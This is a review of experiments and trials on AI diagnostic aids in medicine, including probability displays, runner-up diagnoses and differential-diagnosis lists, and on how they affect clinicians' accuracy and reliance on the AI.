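Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, asked students to play patients with stomach complaints. A simulated system first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the evidence it had. After several simulated weeks without lasting improvement, it changed to the correct diagnosis, coeliac disease.

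In the first experiment, with 80 students, one group saw a weekly bar chart of how likely each disease was, along with a written justification. These students gave higher ratings than students who saw no explanation, mainly around the time the diagnosis changed. The second experiment, with 113 other students, compared written reasons alone with the same reasons plus charts or past examples. Charts and examples both raised satisfaction when the diagnosis changed, but written reasons alone did no better than no explanation. No group saw a chart without text, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of displaying likelihoods.

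The study could not show that the charts improved decisions, because the students had no diagnosis to make and the system reached the same diagnoses whatever the students saw. The charts made people more satisfied just when the first diagnosis was turning out to be wrong. That was reasonable here, because the system had made the best use of its evidence, but a chart from a badly trained model might reassure people just as well. Alam and Mueller warn against treating satisfaction and trust as signs of accuracy.

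Students who began with a tutorial on how the system works later reported understanding its method better than students who had no tutorial, but they were no more satisfied during the case.

### A benchmark for reliance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance can lead to contradictions. A person who does worse with the AI's help than the AI does alone seems to rely on it too little, yet most of her errors may come from accepting bad advice. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own, and compare her score with the score an ideal decision-maker could achieve.

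In an invented example, a doctor and an AI each diagnose 100 patients. They agree on 60 and are right about 54 of them. On the other 40, the AI is right about 22, the doctor about 14, and neither about 4. The doctor then makes her final decisions, following the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements:

| Way of deciding | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always keep the doctor's diagnosis | 68 |
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 76 |
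| Choose the better diagnosis every time (benchmark) | 90 |
| Choose as well as possible while following the AI 30 times | 86 |
| The doctor's actual decisions | 77 |

Collaboration could add at most 14 correct diagnoses to the baseline, but the doctor adds only one. She loses four (90 − 86), or 29% of the possible gain, by following the AI too often, which is the reliance loss. She loses another nine (86 − 77), or 64%, by following it in the wrong cases, which is the discrimination loss.

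Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and showing reasons for the top two answers did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. If doctors behave in the same way, a second diagnosis has to help them recognize which first diagnoses are wrong, because merely making them more sceptical would address only the smaller problem.

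The benchmark is an estimate. The main version assumes an ideal decision-maker could have predicted the outcomes in the data, which sets the standard too high, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions. The method also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, while a runner-up can add a third. In the invented example, if the runner-up is right in three of the four disagreements where both the person and the AI were wrong, the benchmark rises from 90 to 93.

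### Isolating the runner-up's effect

A trial with five groups of doctors could separate the effect of the runner-up from the effects of everything else on the screen:

| Group | What the doctor sees | What a comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | How doctors do alone |
| B | First diagnosis with its confidence | Against A: the effect of the AI's advice |
| C | The same, plus the runner-up | Against B: the effect of the runner-up |
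| D | The same as C, plus reasons for both | Against C: the effect of the reasons |
| E | The same as B, plus an arbitrary alternative | Against C: whether the model's choice of alternative matters |

If groups C and E improve equally over group B, the model's second choice helps no more than an arbitrary alternative. Seeing any alternative may help by prompting doctors to think again. The arbitrary alternative should be a believable diagnosis for the same complaint, since doctors would dismiss an absurd one. The trial should show both alternatives without probabilities, because otherwise a runner-up at 0.37 and an arbitrary diagnosis at 0.03 would differ in displayed probability as well as in diagnosis. A further group could see the runner-up with its probability.

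Each doctor should stay in one group, because a doctor who has learned to consider alternatives may keep doing so when the screen no longer shows them. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first would provide the data needed for the reliance benchmark, but it can change how they use the advice. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

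The trial must include cases in which the second-most-probable diagnosis is correct, and its size depends on how common they are. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrected diagnoses from 10% to 20% of such cases, each group must make about 200 decisions on them. If they make up 15% of all cases and each doctor reads 20 cases, each doctor makes three of these decisions. A trial with five groups then needs at least 67 doctors per group, or about 335 in all, and somewhat more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike.

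### Tests, delay and harm

A second-most-probable prediction can change care without changing the doctor's diagnosis, so a count of changed diagnoses leaves out some of its effects. For example, a doctor who sees "heart failure" listed second may still diagnose pneumonia but order an ultrasound scan of the heart before starting antibiotics. The scan may delay the antibiotics by an hour, or it may reveal a heart problem.

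Trials should record which tests doctors order, how many of those tests change the treatment, how long patients wait for the right treatment, and how many patients are treated for a disease they don't have. Studies that use written cases can show only what doctors say they would order, so measuring delay and harm requires real patients.

Serious harm is also hard to study because it is rare. A trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in serious harm from 1.0% to 0.8% of patients. Walusimbi and colleagues plan a study of at least 500 patients in Uganda. Five hundred patients would be enough to measure a diagnostic accuracy of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points, but far too few to detect such a small difference in harm.

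## Experiments with class probabilities on medical images

Clinicians who diagnose skin lesions from images do better when the screen gives a probability for every possible diagnosis. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the diagnoses below the first, because nobody in the main experiments saw only the model's first choice. Those experiments compared the full set of probabilities with no help, or with displays that named no diagnosis.

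### Seven diagnoses for a skin lesion

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared four kinds of help. The 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They looked at images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, and chose one of seven diagnoses for each. The researchers classed three diagnoses, including melanoma, as malignant and the other four, including ordinary moles, as benign.

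Each test had 28 images, four of each diagnosis. Participants diagnosed an image without help, then saw one of four kinds of help and answered again. A neural network produced three of these, and the fourth used the answers of 511 people who had rated the images earlier.

| Help on the screen | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
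| Network's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often earlier raters chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

The two displays that failed did not name a likely diagnosis. A malignancy probability of 84% suggests cancer, but a doctor still has to decide which of the three malignant diagnoses is right. Participants shown similar images, four for each diagnosis, had to compare up to 28 small pictures with the lesion and draw their own conclusion. They enlarged few of these pictures, and fewer as the test went on.

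The comparison therefore shows that people name diagnoses more accurately when the software also names them, but not that they need to see all seven. Every test had equal numbers of each diagnosis, so someone who always copied the network's first choice would have scored about 77.7% on average, the network's mean accuracy across the seven. Participants who saw the probabilities scored 77.0%, so they could have done as well by reading only the top entry.

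Tschandl and colleagues needed more than one clinician to exceed the network's accuracy. On 600 images, the network's first choice was right 76.9% of the time, and the pooled answers of groups of raters were right 73.7% of the time. Combining the pooled answers with the network's probabilities raised accuracy to 81.0%.

### Keeping or changing a diagnosis

Participants' decisions to change or keep their diagnoses provide some evidence about the network's lower-ranked diagnoses. When participants changed a diagnosis, they almost always switched to the network's first choice. When they kept one that differed from the first choice, the network had typically ranked it second or third. They were also more likely to switch when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than their own diagnosis.

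Suppose a doctor thinks a lesion is a mole, but the network's top prediction is melanoma. She will probably keep her diagnosis if the screen shows melanoma at 0.55 and mole at 0.40, but will probably change it if the screen shows melanoma at 0.93 and mole at 0.02.

If the runner-up influenced these decisions, it did so mainly by supporting a diagnosis the participant had already made. It could have prevented switches to the model's first choice, which would have helped when that choice was wrong and hurt when it was right. Participants hardly ever adopted the runner-up as a new idea, although this is the benefit designers usually hope for.

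The network's probability of 0.40 may not even have supported the doctor's diagnosis. A lesion that the network ranks as a possible mole may also look like one to the doctor, so she might have kept her diagnosis without seeing the probability.

The results also depended on participants' confidence, which Tschandl and colleagues inferred from how quickly each person answered compared with their usual speed. Participants changed 14.7% of the diagnoses they were confident about and 37.5% of the rest. Experts with more than ten years' experience gained 13.4 percentage points from the probabilities when they were not confident and nothing when they were. There were only about 15 such experts, so these figures are imprecise.

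The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for the experts. The least experienced also tended to accept output that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they were confident. They gained the most overall, but the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18).

In a smaller test, 11 physicians reconsidered skin lesions that they had examined in person months earlier. They saw the images and the network's probabilities without being told that the patients had been theirs. Their share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. They now chose to monitor 7 of 45 benign lesions instead of cutting them out. A second look without the network might also have changed some of these decisions.

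### Deliberately wrong probabilities

Tschandl and colleagues then tested what happens when the probabilities are wrong. They took images that the network had diagnosed correctly and rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. The 155 participants saw these images mixed with others that showed the network's real output.

The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the real output and fell by 6.3 points with the altered output. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable to the altered output. If participants were right about 64% of the time unaided, as in the first experiment, the fall means they abandoned roughly one in ten of their correct diagnoses. They resisted the wrong output far more often than they followed it, perhaps partly because they had already committed to an answer.

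The seven probabilities did not prevent this loss, but the second-most-probable diagnosis was unlikely to help in this test. If the researchers simply swapped two probabilities, the correct diagnosis would have received the probability of a random wrong one, which was usually small. A network's ordinary mistakes may be less severe. For example, it might give melanoma 0.50 and the correct diagnosis, a mole, 0.45, and a doctor who had already diagnosed a mole could see that the two were close.

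The altered probabilities would also have looked as decisive as the real ones. A chart that gives 0.95 to the wrong diagnosis has the same pattern of bars as one that gives 0.95 to the correct diagnosis, so participants could detect the fault only by examining the lesion.

### A clue outside the lesion

The probabilities also didn't show what the network had used to distinguish the diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues examined this with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. When the network predicted actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by years of sun exposure, it responded more to the skin around the lesion than when it predicted other diagnoses.

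This made medical sense. Sun damage is always present in the skin around an actinic keratosis but not necessarily around other kinds of lesion, so it helps distinguish the diagnosis. The researchers thought people missed this clue because they concentrate on the lesion itself. Participants in the main experiment also gained most from the probabilities when diagnosing actinic keratosis, with an improvement of 31.5 percentage points.

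Medical students diagnosed images before and after a lecturer taught them the clue. The share of actinic keratoses they recognized rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and their accuracy across all seven diagnoses rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. Practice may account for part of the improvement, but the students had learned something they could use without software.

### Newer skin experiments

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, repeated part of this work with PanDerm, a stronger model they trained on more than two million skin images. They asked 41 clinicians to choose among the same seven diagnoses, first alone and then with PanDerm's probability for each, shown as bars and numbers. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 69% to 80%.

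| Clinicians' skill | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low | 17 percentage points |
| Medium | 12 percentage points |
| High | 6 percentage points |

PanDerm alone scored 81%, so clinicians who saw the probabilities again did about as well as if they had copied its first choice. The experiment confirms that the result holds with a better model, but it is not a fully independent check, because it used the same online platform and set of test images as the earlier experiment and involved some of the same researchers.

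In another experiment, Yan and colleagues showed 37 participants PanDerm's top three diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. The participants were dermatology specialists and trainees, general practitioners and other health professionals. Each saw up to 50 ordinary photographs from a pool covering 128 conditions. For each photograph, they wrote a first diagnosis and up to two alternatives, which they could revise after seeing PanDerm's list.

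Participants' own lists contained the correct diagnosis in 63.4% of cases, up from 54%. This measure favours showing several diagnoses, because a participant can copy one from the model's list without giving up her first choice. A doctor who writes "eczema" and adds the model's "psoriasis" underneath improves her score if psoriasis is right, although she might still treat the patient for eczema.

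Participants' first diagnoses improved less. Dermatologists scored them from 1 (a potentially dangerous mistake) to 4 (an exact match), and the average rose from 2.83 to 3.08. PanDerm's first choices averaged 3.6, so participants gained only about a third as much as they would have by copying the model every time.

Yan and colleagues describe this as clinicians keeping their autonomy and using the advice selectively. By the study's own scores, however, it is underreliance, because the advice participants declined was better on average than the answers they kept. Their freedom to disagree would be more useful with a less accurate model. The averages combine cases where PanDerm was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether the suggestions participants rejected were correct.

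The list of three may not explain this result. Clinicians who saw all seven probabilities came close to the model's accuracy, but they chose among seven named diagnoses, which is very different from writing one of 128 conditions from memory, and the images and scoring also differed.

Participants without dermatology training changed their diagnoses more than twice as often as those with it (28.6% against 12.9%). Averaged over the 128 conditions, the share of their lists containing the correct diagnosis also rose more, by 16.5 percentage points compared with 10.3 for the dermatology group. Clinicians without this training are often the first to see skin complaints. Jain, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis*, had earlier studied a tool for primary care physicians and nurse practitioners who assess skin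 problems remotely (teledermatology).

The displays in skin studies differ so much that pooling the results would not easily isolate the effect of showing alternative diagnoses. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, lists both a study that displayed the top three diagnoses and the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, which used several formats.

In an experiment reported in ReachMD's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), 2,345 lay Americans judged skin cases using ordinary web tools, an app with a model's predictions, or the same app with differential diagnoses chosen by dermatologists. Comparing the two app groups can show how much the quality of the suggestions matters, but not whether a second suggestion adds anything to the first.

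### Three scores for breathless patients

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a display much like the one for the breathless patient. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD each were to be the cause.

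According to the trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the model gave each of the three diseases a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to have caused the patient's condition. Each participant saw three cases with a standard model's scores and three with scores from a deliberately biased model. HealthDay (2023) reports that participants also judged two cases without AI as a baseline. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

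The standard model improved accuracy, with a significant gain of 4.4 percentage points in the paper's main finding, while the biased model reduced it. All the participants had seen scores for the two other diseases, so those scores did not prevent the loss. They may have made it smaller, but the trial could not test this because no group saw only the highest score.

Whether the other scores help depends on how the bias affects them. Suppose an 85-year-old has heart failure, and an accurate model would score heart failure at 80 and pneumonia at 25. A model biased toward pneumonia in very old patients might raise pneumonia to 90 and leave heart failure at 80. The doctor would then see two strong candidates and have a reason to look again. But if the bias also lowered heart failure to 20, the scores would strongly favor the wrong disease.

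The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. For some biased models, they clearly showed that the model was responding to something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the serious fall in accuracy. The scores for the other diseases revealed less about the fault than the explanations did, so they would probably give little protection on their own.

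Jabbour and colleagues counted each disease as a separate assessment and measured accuracy as the share of assessments that were correct. A clinician who correctly diagnoses heart failure but wrongly adds pneumonia still gets two of three assessments right. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those of the skin experiments, in which people had to choose one diagnosis and a second choice could only replace the first.

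### X-rays with a single suggestion

Experiments that show clinicians only one diagnosis give some idea of how much they gain without alternatives. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) gave 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, 12 chest X-rays each. The physicians chose from 14 possible answers. The model's diagnosis was right for two thirds of the images.

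| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| The model's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| The diagnosis with the relevant area highlighted | 65% | 25% |
| The diagnosis with four example X-rays of it | 69% | 27% |

Naming one diagnosis raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when it was right and by 3 when it was wrong. The average gain over all the images was about 14 points, close to the 13.3 that Tschandl and colleagues found with seven probabilities. The physicians, images and tasks differed, but the similarity shows that an improvement of this size doesn't require a list of alternatives.

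The similar skin images in the earlier experiment did not help when participants had to infer a diagnosis from them. With the X-rays, by contrast, the software named the diagnosis first, and physicians could use the examples to check it. Accuracy was slightly higher with the examples than with the diagnosis alone, but the margins of error were about 12 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

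In the right-hand column, a single wrong diagnosis seems to have done no harm, whereas the altered skin probabilities did. This difference is more likely due to the choice of cases than to the number of diagnoses on the screen. Solomon and colleagues used X-rays on which the model had made real mistakes. These were hard for physicians too, who got only 24% right unaided and so had few correct answers to lose. Tschandl and colleagues made the predictions wrong for images that the network had diagnosed correctly, which people had probably found easier.

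Accuracy also doesn't show whether physicians copied the model's mistakes. A physician who would have chosen one wrong diagnosis but accepts a different wrong one from the model scores zero either way. Solomon and colleagues conclude at one point that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the model is wrong, and at another that they trust it too much, but their accuracy figures can't show which is true.

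Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, measured agreement with the model directly. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants answered that the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. If they wanted to compare pneumonia with an alternative such as heart failure, they had to think of the alternative themselves.

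Written explanations of the model's suggestion led to significant overreliance, and adding a map of the relevant area of the image reduced it. Accurate medical details in an explanation made people more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the explanation, which radiologists had rated highly, led participants to accept the suggestion.

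## Trials of diagnosis lists with physicians

Physicians who see a software-generated list of possible diagnoses often copy entries from it, but the lists have not reliably made them more accurate. Trial results range from no measurable benefit in Swiss emergency departments to clear gains on difficult written cases, where physicians could also question the software about its suggestions.

No group in these studies saw only the first entry on a list. The studies can therefore show the effect of a whole list, or of a tool that includes one, but not how much the later entries add to the first.

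### Ten diagnoses and two minutes

In some Japanese hospitals, patients answer questions on a tablet in the waiting room. The software turns their answers into a medical history and lists ten possible diagnoses for the physician. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) tested whether the list helps physicians who already have the history.

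Twenty-two physicians at Dokkyo Medical University each worked through 16 written cases based on real patients, with conditions such as pneumonia, heart failure and pancreatitis. For each case, they read the patient's vital signs and the history taken by the software, and had two minutes to write down up to three diagnoses. A randomly chosen half also saw the software's list of possible diagnoses. The researchers picked the cases so that the list contained the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16.

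An answer counted as correct if any of the physician's diagnoses was right:

| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Correct diagnosis not on the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a rise of about 15 percentage points, and the confidence interval for the overall difference runs from −9.8 to 12.1 points, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

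The first two rows suggest that the list made physicians more accurate when it contained the correct diagnosis and less accurate when it didn't. If those differences were real, the list would improve overall accuracy wherever it contained the correct diagnosis in more than about 41% of cases. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) reports that the list contained the correct diagnosis for 45% of 381 patients at the hospital that supplied the cases. At that rate, the list would raise physicians' accuracy there by less than one percentage point.

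Physicians made both kinds of reliance error. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, they left that diagnosis out of 14 of their 88 answers. In 26 of all 176 answers, they wrote only wrong diagnoses that were on the list. The list may not have caused all 26, because physicians who never saw it often thought of the same diseases.

This trial isolates the effect of the list better than most, because both groups had the same patient histories. However, it tests all ten diagnoses together, including the first.

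### Which diagnoses physicians copied

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the same answers in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, counting how many of the physicians' diagnoses matched an entry on the software's list. The share was 70.2% when the physicians had the list and 55.1% when they didn't, so the difference of about 15 percentage points is a better estimate of the list's influence than the 70.2%.

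| Physicians | Matched with the list | Matched without it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 79.3% | 52.5% | 26.8 |
| Residents | 69.9% | 54.6% | 15.3 |
| Attending physicians | 63.7% | 56.4% | 7.3 |
| Those who said they trusted the AI | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23.0 |
| Those who said they did not | 60.8% | 55.2% | 5.6 |

Without the list, all these groups matched the software about equally often. With the list, agreement with the software rose much more among interns and physicians who trusted the AI than among the others. The differences for attending physicians and for those who distrusted the AI were not significant. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and only three interns saw the list, so the exact figures for interns are unreliable.

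Physicians drew more on the list for their second and third diagnoses than for their first. The share of diagnoses matching the list rose by 10 percentage points in first place, 18 in second and 19 in third. Similarly, clinicians who saw three suggested diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions improved their own lists of diagnoses more than their first choices.

The list influenced physicians about as much when it lacked the correct diagnosis as when it included it. In cases where it lacked the correct diagnosis, 56.1% of the diagnoses made by physicians who saw the list were on it, compared with 39.9% among physicians who had not seen it. In cases where it included the correct diagnosis, the figures were 84.1% and 70.9%.

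Harada and colleagues took the gap between 84% and 56% as a sign that physicians could tell to some degree when the list was wrong, and a few participants said they had sensed it. But the physicians who never saw the list had almost the same gap, 71% to 40%. A simpler explanation is that the lists containing the right answer more often included diseases the physicians would have thought of anyway.

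### Asking physicians to judge the list

Physicians might copy fewer mistakes if they first had to consider whether the list was right. Sakamoto and colleagues tested this with 20 physicians and 20 cases from the same software. Everyone saw the list of ten diagnoses and had three minutes per case. The researchers also asked half of the physicians whether the list contained the correct diagnosis for each case.

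The physicians who had to answer this question diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, and the others 46%, but the difference was not significant. Because both groups saw the list, the experiment measured the effect of the question, not the usefulness of the list.

The answers show why the question didn't help:

| | Physician thought the correct diagnosis was listed | Physician thought it was not |
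|---|---|---|
| It was listed | 87 | 13 |
| It was not listed | 64 | 36 |

Physicians believed that 151 of the 200 lists contained the correct diagnosis, but only 100 did. They were right in 61.5% of their judgements, compared with 50% for someone who always said yes.

When physicians judged the list correctly, they also diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues treat good judgement of the list as contributing to diagnostic accuracy. But knowing the diagnosis could equally help physicians judge the list, since a physician who recognizes appendicitis can look for it there.

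The question may even have increased trust. Afterwards, physicians who had answered it estimated the software's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% among the others. With ten people in each group, this difference was not significant either. Nobody told the physicians how often the list was right or warned them when they trusted it too much, although earlier research on drone operators had found this useful.

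### A language model on difficult cases

A diagnosis list adds little for an experienced physician in common emergencies. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) used 302 diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2013 and 2023. Twenty US specialists in internal medicine took part, and two read each case.

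Both physicians first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet search and reference works. The other could revise theirs using the same resources and a chat window with a Google language model trained further on medical text. The suggested opening question was a request for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

Physicians' lists included the correct diagnosis in 51.7% of cases after they used the model and 44.4% after they used search, compared with roughly 34% to 36% unaided. Only the comparison between the model and search was randomized, so about 7 percentage points of the improvement can be credited to the model. Much of the improvement over the unaided lists would have come from a second attempt with good reference works.

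The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 89 of these 302 cases and among its first ten in 177. In 88 of the 213 cases where its first diagnosis was wrong (41%), one of the next nine was correct. Software that displayed only the top diagnosis would have left out the correct one in those 88 cases.

The experiment can't show how many of those 88 the physicians picked up, because it tested the tool as a whole. Physicians asked the model a median of two questions per case and received answers of about 200 words that included reasons. They may have learned from the reasons, the follow-up answers or the diagnosis names alone.

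The scoring also rewarded copying the model's list, because a correct diagnosis counted even in tenth place. Physicians using the model still did worse than the model alone, which listed the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases. They probably rejected or overlooked some correct suggestions, but the model's wording and lists could also have differed between their chats and the separate test.

Some of these published cases may have been in the model's training data. The researchers used another Google language model to judge which entries were correct, although specialists' judgements gave broadly similar results. They also had to warn physicians not to ask about findings missing from the case text, because in a pilot the model had produced made-up laboratory values and imaging results. Five participants they interviewed thought the tool was, for now, best suited to teaching.

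### Agreement among eye specialists

Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025) studied AMIE, a later Google system based on the company's Gemini model, in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*. Nine ophthalmologists worked on 100 written cases. For every case, a resident, a fellow (a specialist in further training) and a consultant each gave three ranked diagnoses and a plan. They then read AMIE's response and could revise their answers.

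Besides listing possible diagnoses, the response summarized the findings, gave arguments for and against each diagnosis, named the most likely one, and recommended tests and treatments.

| Who chose | First choice correct before | First choice correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |
| All nine | 84% | 87% |

AMIE's first choice was correct in 83% of cases. With its help, the ophthalmologists were more accurate than either they or AMIE had been alone. Clinicians using class probabilities for skin lesions had not achieved this. The ophthalmologists also ranked the correct diagnosis significantly higher overall, although the residents did not improve.

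However, no one reviewed the cases a second time without AMIE, so part of the gain may have come from reconsidering them. Because the study tested AMIE's complete response, the effect of the list of alternatives can't be separated from the effects of the arguments, the plans or the extra time.

The three ophthalmologists also agreed with one another more often after reading AMIE's response, reaching consensus on the first choice in 77 cases, up from 66. This is welcome if they converged on the right diagnosis, but it would be harmful if they converged on AMIE's mistakes, because a colleague who had read the same response would be less likely to catch the error when giving a second opinion.

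Sevgi and colleagues do not report agreement separately for right and wrong choices, but their totals limit what the split could be. If consensus means that all three made the same first choice, then every case without consensus must include at least one wrong choice, since three correct choices would have been the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first choices out of 300 | 49 | 38 |
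| Cases without consensus | 34 | 23 |
| Wrong choices left over for cases with consensus | At most 15 | At most 15 |
| Cases where all three made the same wrong choice | At most 5 | At most 5 |

The number of cases with a unanimous correct choice therefore rose from at most 66 to at least 72. At least 6 of the 11 additional agreements were on the right diagnosis, but the other 5 could have been on a wrong one, raising shared errors from none to five.

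This is fairly reassuring, but the case writers designed each description to point to one diagnosis, and the ophthalmologists were usually right from the start. Shared mistakes would be more likely in harder cases. One participant wrote, "when the AI feels inappropriate, I start to doubt my own judgement."

Participants found the lists too long and wanted more emphasis on the leading diagnosis, but they also wanted dangerous conditions to stand out even when unlikely, such as an aneurysm in a patient with a painful third cranial nerve palsy. They asked for essential tests to be listed separately from those that could wait.

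How software presents its reasons may matter less for accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented explanations of a diagnosis to 22 general practitioners as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, but participants chose correctly more than 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

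### A list tool in four emergency departments

The DDX-BRO ("differential diagnosis broadening") trial tested a list of possible diagnoses with real patients. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) describe how four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without the program Isabel Pro. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, all of which can have many causes.

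In the periods with Isabel Pro, a resident took the patient's history, did an examination and typed in the relevant findings. The program returned a list of diagnoses to consider, and the resident decided which tests to order. Research nurses reminded residents to use the program, and the residents used it for all but 40 of the 559 patients in those periods.

The main outcome was a sign of a possible diagnostic problem within about 14 days: an unplanned return for care, a change of diagnosis, an unexpected transfer to intensive care, or death.

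| Result | With the program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign of trouble | 18% | 18% |
| Diagnosis later changed | 7% | 9% |
| Unplanned care within 7 days | 10% | 7% |
| Unplanned care within 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| Computed tomography scan | 40% | 38% |
| No alternative diagnosis recorded at discharge | 79% | 78% |

The program did not measurably reduce the main outcome. The confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 18% to about 14% or a rise to about 23%, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The higher rate of unplanned care at 7 days was statistically significant, but it was one of many secondary results, and the rates at 3 and 14 days did not differ significantly.

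The last row is the most relevant to alternative diagnoses. A tool intended to broaden the differential had no visible effect on the number of diagnoses that doctors recorded. They may still have considered more possibilities and excluded them before the patient went home, which a discharge record would not show.

The main outcome was also an indirect measure. Senior doctors reviewed the records of 100 patients and found a missed opportunity for a better diagnosis in 54% of those with a sign of trouble and 4% of the others. Nearly half of the patients with a sign of trouble had therefore apparently received a reasonable diagnosis, so a better list could not have helped them much.

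*DDX-BRO* comes closer than the language-model studies to testing a plain list, because the program supplied suggestions without a conversation. But it compared usual care with the whole routine of entering findings and reading the output, so it can't show whether the lower entries were more or less useful than the first.

Hautz and colleagues offer several reasons why lists do better on written cases. A written case presents all the important information at once, so the reader's main task is to think of the right disease. In an emergency department, doctors may fail to notice or collect a finding, and the program can't use information that nobody enters. Doctors there also treat several patients at a time and are often interrupted. In this trial, every resident also discussed each patient with a senior colleague, who could suggest a missed diagnosis without software.

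Later changes of diagnosis were less common with the program in women (7% against 13%) but not in men. Hautz and colleagues had planned to look at the sexes separately but did not expect this result, and they present it as a question for further research.

In its press release, *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, the University of Bern drew a much wider conclusion than the trial supports. The trial tested one program in 2022 and 2023. Hautz and colleagues write that systems that explain their suggestions or hold a structured conversation might have different effects.

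Earlier use of Isabel in children's emergency care looked more promising. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports that the program kept doctors from missing an important diagnosis in a small but significant number of cases. The paediatricians used it when they wanted diagnostic help, although poor access to computers often prevented them, while the Swiss residents had to use it for every patient in the trial. A list may be more useful to a doctor who is already uncertain.

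### A list before the appointment

AMIE has also talked to patients before they see a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) arranged for 100 adults in Boston to chat with it up to five days before their urgent-care appointments. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. The primary care clinician received the transcript, a summary and the list of diagnoses before the visit. A physician watched every chat and could stop it.

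The study had a single arm, with no comparison group of patients without AMIE. This design can establish whether such a service is workable. Of 114 patients who started a chat, 100 completed it, and the supervising physicians never had to stop one for safety. With no safety stops in 100 chats, their true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Clinicians who answered the survey generally found the material useful.

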